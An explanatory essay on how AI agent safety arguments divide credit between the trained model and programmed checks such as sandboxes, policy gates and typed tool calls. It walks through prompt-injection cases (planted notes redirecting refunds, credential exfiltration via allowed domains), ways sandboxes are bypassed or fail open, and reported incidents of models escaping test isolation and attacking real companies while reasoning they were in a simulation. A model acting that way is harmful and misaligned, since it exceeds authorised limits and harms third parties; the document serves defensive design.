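# Which parts of an AI agent carry its safety argument: the learned model or the programmed checks

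## How an agent is built from learned and programmed parts, and what it means to credit one

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model is usually a large language model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. It takes in text and can only produce more text, so to cancel a flight or pay out money it needs an agent scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it data and carries out its actions.

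Every agent has learned parts and programmed parts. A learned part is any component whose behaviour comes from training, including a second model that grades or translates the main model's output. A programmed part is any component whose behaviour is set by code that people can read, test and sometimes prove correct.

Showing that an agent is safe requires different evidence for its learned and programmed parts. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin observes that standard verification techniques suit most software that works by explicit symbols and logic, but cannot handle a trained network whose internal workings resist analysis. Statistical testing could in theory provide the missing evidence, though Ladkin adds that its use for safety-related software is controversial. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), Morikawa and Matsubara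 point out that a learned component can give a wrong output even when its developers followed a reliable process throughout.

### One refund, from request to database

Suppose a logged-in customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a flight to Lisbon and refund the ticket. The airline refunds any ticket within 24 hours of purchase, and after that only if the fare is refundable. The request goes through eight steps.

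1. Programmed: the scaffold puts together a block of text containing the airline's instructions and refund policy, the customer's message, and a list of tools with the arguments each one needs. It sends this text to the model.
2. Learned: the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call asks for the customer's bookings.
3. Programmed: the scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's text. The customer has two flights to Lisbon, one this Friday and one in March.
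4. Learned: the model picks the Friday flight, treats the fare as refundable, and produces two more tool calls, one to cancel the booking and one to pay €420 back to a card. Each of these is a proposal, meaning an action that the model asks for, before anything has happened.
5. Programmed: an adapter, which is code that reads the state of the outside world, fetches the facts that matter. These are the owner of the booking, the fare type, the time of purchase, the amount paid, the card that paid it and any earlier refund.
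6. Programmed: the gate compares the proposals and the facts with a specification, a formal statement of what the agent may do. It then allows, refuses or rewrites each proposal.
7. Programmed: the executor carries out whatever the gate allowed. It changes the booking's status in the database and sends the payment order.
8. Learned: the model receives the result and writes to the customer that the refund is on its way.

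Only steps 2, 4 and 8 are learned, and none of them accesses the database. Everything that changes a record or moves money runs through readable code. If a designer leaves out the gate, step 4 leads straight to step 7, and the refund policy exists only in the model's instructions.

Even a good gate leaves a lot undecided. Both Lisbon bookings belong to this customer and both may qualify for a refund, so the gate will pass the cancellation of the wrong one. It also does not check step 8, where the model might announce a refund that the gate has just refused. These cases are part of the residual, the requirements and failures that no check decides and that are left to the model's own behaviour or to people. A gate can also err on the questions it does decide. Its miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable proposals that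 it refuses.

An agent can go wrong through honest mistakes, but it also takes in text from people who may want to misuse it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read as data, such as a web page, an email or the notes field of a booking. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel of text, so the model may act on the planted instructions as if its user had written them.

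Suppose a dishonest travel agent writes in the notes field that refunds for this booking must go to a different card. The lookup in step 3 gives the model this note, and the model may then propose a refund to the attacker's card in step 4. A gate that permits refunds only to the card used for payment will block that refund, however the model interpreted the note. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, reports that OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks, considers it unclear whether there is any foolproof way to prevent such attacks inside the model.

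Researchers use separate benchmarks for mistakes and for attacks. τ²-bench simulates customer service at an airline, a shop or a phone company. It gives the agent a written policy, tools and a simulated customer, and scores whether the agent resolves the case correctly. AgentDojo gives an agent office, banking and travel tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attacker's goal is achieved.

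### Safety arguments and credit

A safety argument, which engineers usually call a safety case, is a structured set of claims, evidence and assumptions meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

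Assurance credit is the share of risk reduction that a safety argument attributes to one part and must support with evidence about that part. Suppose the airline argues that overpayments will be rare because the gate caps every refund at the amount paid. This credits the gate, so the airline must give its reviewers tests of the gate, a reading of its code, perhaps a proof, and some reason to believe that the adapter fetches the right amount. If the airline argues instead that the model almost never proposes an overpayment, the evidence has to come from trials of the model under realistic conditions, and it becomes outdated when the airline changes models. A part can also be useful without receiving credit. The model may well get nearly all refunds right, but the airline can leave that out of the argument and treat it as extra safety margin.

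Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for advanced AI. They think developers tend to argue that a system is safe because tests before release found nothing bad. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is approved on the basis of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. A gate, unlike a clean test record, is a design decision that developers can cite in a safety argument. But Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case into separate pieces, such as one for pretraining alone, because the stages of development affect one another. Their objection is about stages, but it applies to components too. Crediting each part separately means little unless a larger argument covers how the parts fit together.

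### The reference monitor

Engineers have been crediting simple parts instead of complex ones for more than fifty years. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a malicious user with a legitimate account could write programs to reach other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) attributes the idea to earlier work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others.

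The study set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, and any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case. In the second volume, "small enough" means capable of proof.

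Anderson showed how a real machine, the Honeywell 635, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, and testers had already broken into it several times.

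An agent can have the same defect. If the refund gate checks calls to the payment tool but the agent also has a command line and the database password, the gate may deserve no credit even if it works perfectly, because the agent could bypass it.

The Next Web applies the 1972 conditions to the model itself, and the model fails all of them. Injected text can override its instructions, it cannot reliably tell an instruction from data, and nobody can audit billions of parameters. The piece concludes that enforcement has to sit in a small policy engine outside the model. That conclusion is persuasive for rules that people can write down, but the piece too readily assumes that an external engine is always invoked. Whether it is depends on how the particular scaffold was built, and the airline has to demonstrate that every route to the payment system passes through the gate.

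The monitor also depends on user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, all of which Anderson left out. A thief who logs in with the customer's password will get past a perfect refund gate. The wrong Lisbon cancellation will also get past it, because an access list records what a user may do, not what the user meant.

### The Simplex architecture

A reference monitor can only allow or refuse a command. This is often not enough in control engineering, because refusing a command can leave a machine moving with nothing in control of it. The Simplex architecture adds a fallback. A monitor switches control between a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify and a simple one that engineers have verified.

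In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. In his example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A short check then tests whether the result is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may run. If the fast program finishes late or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and a human could replace the fast program without weakening the proof.

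Sorting is an unusually easy case, because a quick check fully determines whether the answer is right. A flight computer may have no such check for a steering command, so Simplex tests only whether the aircraft will still be within its stability margin after the command. The monitor rejects commands from the complex controller that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without establishing that they are correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

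In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the wider family of designs that includes Simplex. They treat the safeguard as a function that takes the current state x and the main controller's desired input u_des, and returns an actual input u_act. This actual input must keep the system safe and, subject to that, stay as close to u_des as possible. If engineers can verify this function, the guarantee holds for any main controller, so they can replace the controller without repeating the verification. This is a large advantage for agents, whose operators change models often. By comparison, Morikawa and Matsubara expect a learned system that carries its own safety requirements to need complete revalidation after any retraining.

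The same tutorial distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. The constraint set C_A contains every state that currently satisfies all the rules. The safe set C_S is a subset of C_A, chosen so that a system that starts in C_S stays there under its controller. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in C_A because it has not hit anything, but it is not in C_S.

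A gate that checks each of the refund agent's calls separately might allow a flight cancellation one minute before the 24-hour limit, then refuse the refund one minute after the limit. Both decisions follow the policy, but the customer loses both the flight and the money. To prevent this, the gate would have to confirm that the refund can go through before allowing the cancellation.

Simplex has limits that matter when assigning credit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating-system crash that takes down the monitor or the simple controller therefore removes the protection. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

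The design is now used with learned components. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with deep-learning controllers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make it the runtime layer of a broader scheme for vehicles and drones, and argue that engineers should focus on assuring the whole system and put less effort into evaluating the model. They also caution that a vehicle's monitor depends on a description of the road that comes from neural perception and carries that network's errors. The refund adapter can stay a programmed part because it only reads rows from a database, but a car's adapter is largely learned, so even a perfectly coded monitor depends on training.

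### Decomposition in the car standard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, makes credit an explicit grade. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. Functions with no safety requirement are labeled QM, for quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement derived from others normally inherits the highest level among them.

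The exception is decomposition, in which engineers may split one requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. A level D requirement can become C plus A, or B plus B. It can also become D plus QM, where one element keeps the full level and the other has none. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives this last option for every level.

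Morikawa and Matsubara apply this kind of split to machine learning. They place a safety monitor outside the learned component, where it can stop the component or substitute a safe value. If the two are sufficiently independent, the learned component counts as unrelated to safety, and engineers develop the monitor to the level the learned component would have needed. The safety argument then credits only the monitor, so engineers must show that the monitor works rather than that the learned component does.

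*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows splitting a requirement this way only if the elements are sufficiently independent and comply with the initial safety requirement. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that without independence, the split requirements go back to the original level. The blog post *Functional Safety Decomposition* gives the example of two aircraft engines that share a fuel line. One break in the line stops both engines, so multiplying their failure rates gives a badly wrong estimate of the chance that both fail. The refund agent would have the same problem if the gate compared the refund with a ticket price that the model had filled in, instead of with the payment record, because one wrong number from the model would make both the model and the gate fail.

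A part can take the whole credit for a requirement only if it can meet the initial requirement by itself. The gate can ensure by itself that no refund exceeds the amount paid, so the airline can give it the whole credit for that requirement and the model none. The gate cannot ensure by itself that the agent cancels the flight the customer had in mind, however good its code is. For that requirement, the airline cannot rate the model QM and rely on the gate alone. It has to give the credit to the model or to a person who confirms the choice.

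The airline's argument therefore has to consider each harm separately. An overpayment happens only if the model proposes it and the gate or the adapter also errs. Money reaches an attacker's card only if the injection works and the gate fails to restrict the card. A single mistake by the model is enough to cancel the wrong Lisbon flight. If the agent can reach the payment system without going through the gate, a single mistake is enough to cause any of these harms. How much of a safety argument the programmed checks can carry depends on which parts would have to fail for each harm to occur.

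## Sandboxes that limit what the agent's commands can reach

A refund has only a few fields, so a gate can check every one. A coding agent's proposals are much harder to check. Suppose an engineer at the airline asks a coding agent to change the refund gate's code and run its tests. The model answers with a shell command, a line of text that starts programs on the engineer's computer. The command may start a test script that starts a dozen other programs, and nobody can tell from the text what all of them will do.

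Designers can limit the process that runs a command instead of judging the command itself. They do this with a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts which files the process can read or change and which other computers it can contact.

### How the operating system confines a command

A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on this to confine shell commands. In its sandbox documentation, Anthropic describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

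1. The scaffold reads the user's settings and works out which folders a command may write to and which internet domains it may reach.
2. It starts the command as a process with reduced rights. Linux does this with a tool called bubblewrap, and macOS with a built-in framework called Seatbelt.
3. Whenever the process tries to open or change a file, the kernel applies the limits. If the file is off limits, the program gets an error such as "Operation not permitted".
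4. The process has no direct route to the internet. It can only connect to a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and compares the name of the requested site with the allowed domains. That list starts empty.
5. Every program that the command starts is under the same limits.
6. The scaffold returns the output, including any errors, to the model.

None of these steps depends on what the model intended. Suppose a planted note in a software library leads the model to add a line that sends the engineer's passwords to a stranger's server. That server is not on the proxy's list, so the connection fails. It would also fail if the model had added the line by mistake or to do harm. The sandbox is a reference monitor for processes, and a safety argument can rely on it without any evidence about the model.

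Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections work in such a case. The test used a single prompt, so 24 in 25 is not a general failure rate, but it shows that the model can sometimes contribute almost nothing to safety.

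File limits and network limits depend on each other. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, so the network limit is often all that stops a command from sending those credentials elsewhere. Without file limits, a command could tamper with programs that do have network access.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox supports an agent's safety argument only if the code that enforces it works. Anderson wanted that code to be small enough to analyse completely, and sandboxes differ a great deal in how well they meet that standard.

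With process-level restriction, as in Claude Code, the command still runs on the computer's ordinary kernel, so the safety argument depends on that kernel working correctly. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but it is still far larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too big to analyse.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system. Ordinary containers still share the host's kernel, so they do little to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. Their advantage is that they can hold the whole agent, while Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands, as Anthropic points out in its comparison of sandbox environments. Some containers also add a layer in front of the kernel. For example, when Claude runs code on claude.ai, the code runs in gVisor, a program that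 handles most of the container's requests itself and passes few on to the host.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The hypervisor usually has far fewer points of attack than a kernel. Anthropic rates virtual machines as the strongest separation.

Sandbox designs differ in how much code must be trusted and in whether any component can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead to a command running unconfined. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates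 with the model outside, because any failure of the virtual machine had made the product unusable, but kept the code that the agent runs inside. Isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent.

In Anthropic's experience, the large, widely used components (the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter) proved dependable, while a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. The proxy was less trustworthy despite being small, because it had faced far less hostile testing.

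That record does not guarantee that a barrier will hold against a model that is good at finding flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who relies on an isolation layer assumes that the model cannot find a flaw in it that nobody else knows about, and this assumption gets weaker as models improve.

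### Settings in current coding agents

Developers combine the sandbox with an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent, determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar arrangement for the Cursor code editor. The two products' 2026 defaults differ considerably.

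| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Where commands can write | Network access | When a command needs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Project and temporary folders | No domains until someone allows them | Claude may retry outside the sandbox, usually after approval |
| Codex (local) | On | Project and temporary folders | Off | Codex asks for approval |
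| Cursor (recommended mode) | On where the command can work inside it | Project and temporary folders | Nearly 100 common developer domains | A second model reviews the command |

Approvals alone are a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The sandbox lets most commands run without a prompt, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure interruptions rather than how often a sandbox stopped a harmful command, so they cannot serve as evidence of reduced risk in a safety argument.

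Exceptions can remove the protection entirely. Codex and Cursor each offer a mode with no sandbox and no approvals. In Claude Code, a user-created rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, which the user may not realise. Claude Code's file-editing tools and the add-on servers that give it more tools always run outside the shell sandbox. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

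*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's staff cannot switch the sandbox off and that Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar domains. But the company's policy also lets certain common commands, such as those that read a server cluster's logs, run outside the sandbox without approval. The sandbox does not limit these commands, so the safety argument needs separate evidence that they are harmless.

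### Harm through permitted channels

A working sandbox supports the narrow claim that the confined commands cannot change files or contact sites outside the permitted set. The commands can still do harm within that set.

Claude Cowork cannot work without access to Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy approved the transfer because the destination was on its list of allowed domains. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic had wrongly assumed that every use of a trusted destination is safe. It now treats an allowed domain as permission to use every function there, and it has changed the proxy to accept only requests that belong to the user's own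 session.

By that reasoning, Cursor's default list grants a lot, because it includes GitHub and several other services where anyone can open an account and store data. Anthropic warns its users that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data leak out. Anthropic's proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies and by default does not look inside encrypted traffic, so the network limit depends on programs giving the true name of the site they are contacting.

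The sandbox also lets the agent edit the project folder, and those edits can cause harm. While changing the refund gate, the airline's agent could delete the rule that caps a refund at the amount paid. The sandbox would not block the deletion, because editing that code is the agent's job.

### Files that trusted programs act on later

If the engineer accepts the change, the weakened gate will run on the airline's servers, outside the sandbox. Many other project files take effect sooner because programs on the engineer's computer run them automatically. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, gives three examples of such programs: the language server, which analyses code while the engineer types; the make tool, which builds the project; and Git, which records changes to it. All three run outside Zed's sandbox and can execute instructions that the agent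 has left in the project. A design that treats the agent's files as passive data overlooks this risk.

A stronger barrier does not solve the problem if the agent can still change files on the host computer. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in small virtual machines, but according to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent works directly on the user's project folder by default. Its changes appear on the host immediately, including changes to build scripts and Git hooks (commands that Git runs automatically).

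Developers respond by making certain files read-only inside the sandbox, but not all protect the same ones. Codex protects the project's Git data and the folders that hold agent settings. Claude Code protects Git hooks, shell startup files, editor settings and its own folders of skills and commands. Cursor also protects Git hooks and editor settings. It leaves its folders for rules, commands and skills writable, although these can hold instructions for later sessions.

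Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate tool that can confine the entire agent. On Linux, this tool lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it does not protect files that the agent creates later in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to review those files after unattended runs. The list also cannot include the source code that the agent is there to write. The safety argument for that code must rest on whatever checks it before it runs, such as tests, a proof or a human reviewer.

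Loading a file can also cause harm. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, all caused by the program acting on a project folder's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. An outsider's commands could therefore run without the user's consent. Anthropic had assumed that local files were safe to process at startup. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before acting on those settings.

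### Sandboxes that fail to start

These protections work only if the sandbox is running. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without confinement, unless the user or an administrator has set it to exit instead. Zed may also run the command unconfined, with a warning. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* cautions that an agent's sandbox may fall back silently inside a container, where it can lack the privileges it needs. Anthropic's separate sandbox tool fails more safely when its settings file is missing, because it still starts but blocks the network and nearly all writing.

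How a sandbox fails can matter as much to a safety argument as how well it limits the agent when it works. An airline that relies on the sandbox for this argument should require the agent to stop when the sandbox is unavailable, and should show that this setting is active on every engineer's computer.

### The test environments that were online

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that the test environments they had relied on to contain their models were not isolated. They had been measuring the models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. During these tests, developers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking so they can see everything the model can do. Protecting outside systems then depends on the test environment being cut off from the internet.

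Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In three exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The instructions said there was no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access without either company knowing.

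In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked that company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

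In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incident dated from January 2026, and the first review had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports a similar case in which Meta's model reached the internet during testing by Irregular and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration. The article also describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers there had allowed internet access on purpose, so nobody had relied on isolation for safety.

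In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the test environment was wrongly assumed to have no route to the internet, whereas in OpenAI's case the models had to defeat a barrier. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Because the isolation was missing and the usual safeguards were off, the main protection left was the models' own judgement, which performed badly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

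The isolation and the models' judgement also had a common cause of failure. The mistake that left the models with internet access also led the testers to tell them they had none, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that accurate instructions might have changed how the models behaved.

The false instructions do not fully explain the incidents. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless.

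Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems. Even the lower rate is far too high for a safety argument that relies on the model's judgement when the sandbox is missing.

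The missing isolation would have been much easier to detect than a flaw in a model's judgement. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A short script could do part of this validation by trying to reach an outside address before each exercise and cancelling the run if it succeeds, although it would cover only the routes it tries. Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users do a similar test by asking the agent to run a few probe commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

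## Typed actions and policy checks on each tool call

A sandbox limits what a process can reach, regardless of what its commands mean. Many agents never run shell commands. The airline's customer-service agent, for example, acts only through named tools, such as those for cancelling bookings and sending refunds, so a gate can examine each call. How much the safety argument can rely on the gate depends on what the gate can compare the call with.

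### What a type can rule out

The simplest check tests only the form of a call. A type determines which values an argument may have, such as a positive number, a date or one of three fare classes. A schema lists the available tools and the type of each argument. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data.

Developers can check a finished call against the schema, or they can use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything that doesn't fit the schema. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, describes tools that allow only the tokens that match the schema at each step. If the schema requires a number for the refund amount, the model cannot write "as agreed".

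OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in 2024 that a model using Structured Outputs matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, while an older model did so in less than 40%. OpenAI achieved this by constraining the output and by training the model to understand schemas better. OpenAI still offers the feature for tool calls, according to its current guide, *Structured Outputs*.

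The constraint is programmed, so the airline can claim that no malformed call reaches its payment system. But this claim covers only the form of a call. A refund of €420 to an attacker's card would still pass because the amount and card number are valid, and so would a call that cancels the wrong Lisbon flight, because its booking number is valid.

Designers can get slightly more protection from types by removing choices. If the refund tool has no argument for the card, and the executor always refunds the card in the payment record, then no call can specify an attacker's card. But a customer whose card has expired will need help from a person.

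Two experiments suggest that the form of a call reveals little about whether it should be allowed. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy gate on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. The gate stopped 1,702 calls, of which only 17 had arguments that failed the schema. Another 534 named a tool that the agent had no permission to use, which a strict list of tool names could also have caught. Nearly all of the remaining calls, about two-thirds of the total, were well-formed calls to legitimate tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added a schema check to a different tool-calling benchmark, and the check never fired in 200 tasks.

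### Rules that depend on the airline's records

A gate has to check more than the call itself to catch one that is well-formed but forbidden. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it. The rules about who may cancel appear only in the model's instructions. If the model fails to apply one, the tool makes the change and returns no error, and the agent may report success. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, were silent in this way.

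Each of the four gates was a short function that took the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returned "allow" or "reject". The gates could read the database but not change it, and they did not call a model. One checked each cancellation against the fare, the time of purchase, the insurance and the flights already taken. Others checked baggage charges, blocked changes to the number of passengers, and stopped the agent from changing a record it had not read.

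The gates raised the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the forbidden changes had been ruining the tasks. Repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The gates also fired in 43 of 250 runs with the much stronger GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test.

In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The model may believe the customer, but the gate checks the facts in the database. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them.

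The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, while the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42, so almost everything it blocked was acceptable. Both gates are deterministic code, so their mistakes are repeatable. This helps testers find the mistakes, but it also means that a badly written rule fails the same way every time. The researchers evaluated the gates on the same tasks they had in view when writing them, so even the good results need confirmation on new tasks.

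Gates added nothing where the tools already enforced the rules. In the retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation already produces an error, and the success rate was slightly lower with gates (57.8%) than without them (62.5%), a difference that could be chance. An airline that controls its own cancellation tool could build the check into it, and the safety argument would then rest on the tool.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

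The gate that required reading before writing checks what the agent did earlier, but other rules concern what happens later. A gate must allow or block each call immediately, and a payment may be impossible to recall once sent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) determines exactly which rules a gate can enforce under these conditions.

In Ray's model, a run of an agent is a sequence of actions, each with a tool name and its data. A policy P is the set of all infinite sequences that a rule permits. P is a *safety property* if every forbidden sequence has a definite step at which the violation becomes final. In symbols, for every sequence x outside P there is a step n after which no continuation y can make the sequence acceptable again:

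x ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that, for every y, x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P

Good(P) is the set of finite histories that have not reached such a step.

Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the model proposes. The gate must also be *transparent*, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything in a run that obeys the rule. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, because a gate could simply block everything.

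The theorem then states that, for any policy P that permits at least one sequence:

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

RA[T; Π] stands for the sets of histories that the gate's program can recognise. RA is short for register automaton, here a program with a fixed number of states, a few stored values and a separate counter for each customer, card or other key. T is the set of tests the program may apply to these values, such as comparing a total with a limit. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts the gate receives from outside, such as whether a fare is refundable.

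One half of the proof builds a gate that tracks the history with the recognising program and refuses exactly those actions that would take the history out of Good(P). The other half shows that no other policy can be enforced. If P is not a safety property, there is some forbidden sequence in which the agent could still complete an acceptable run after every step. Transparency requires the gate to allow each of those steps, so the whole forbidden sequence takes effect. The gate must also be able to recognise good histories, because a history is good exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

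A gate that must allow or block each call immediately cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken and the payment has already gone through. If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that might have sent the confirmation next. No finite record of the agent's actions can establish that the rule was broken, because a missing confirmation could still arrive. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation came would be able to enforce the rule. The airline can get most of what it wants by requiring the confirmation *before* the payment, because the gate can then detect a violation as soon as the agent proposes an unconfirmed payment.

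A daily spending cap is enforceable as it stands. For each recipient k and day w, the gate keeps a running total, spent(k, w). It allows a payment of v only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. With a cap of €500 per card, a refund of €420 passes, a further €100 on the same day does not, and €80 does. A violation can only happen at a definite payment, and one counter per card and day is enough to recognise it. The day has to come from a trusted clock, because a model that could supply the date could also reset the total.

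The theorem assumes the facts in Π are correct. That is reasonable for a fare class in a database, but much less so for another of Ray's examples, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, because someone or something has to judge whether a text contains personal information. A rule also doesn't help if Π lacks the relevant fact, such as which Lisbon flight the customer meant.

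Ray also asks whether a program can determine if a set of rules could ever block anything. This matters for assurance credit because rules that can never block anything reduce no risk. No program can answer the question in every case if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can always answer it for a restricted language whose counters only go up, and that language can still express spending caps, quotas and bans on sending anything after a customer withdraws access. This gives designers a reason to keep policy languages simple.

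### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard is a gate of this general kind, with a proof that its code makes the decisions its rules require. Sankar and colleagues wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

When the model proposes a call, LeanGuard's adapter takes a snapshot of the database, works out the facts the rules need, and combines them with a log of earlier events. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence. In the paper's running example, a planted note tells a shop's agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account.

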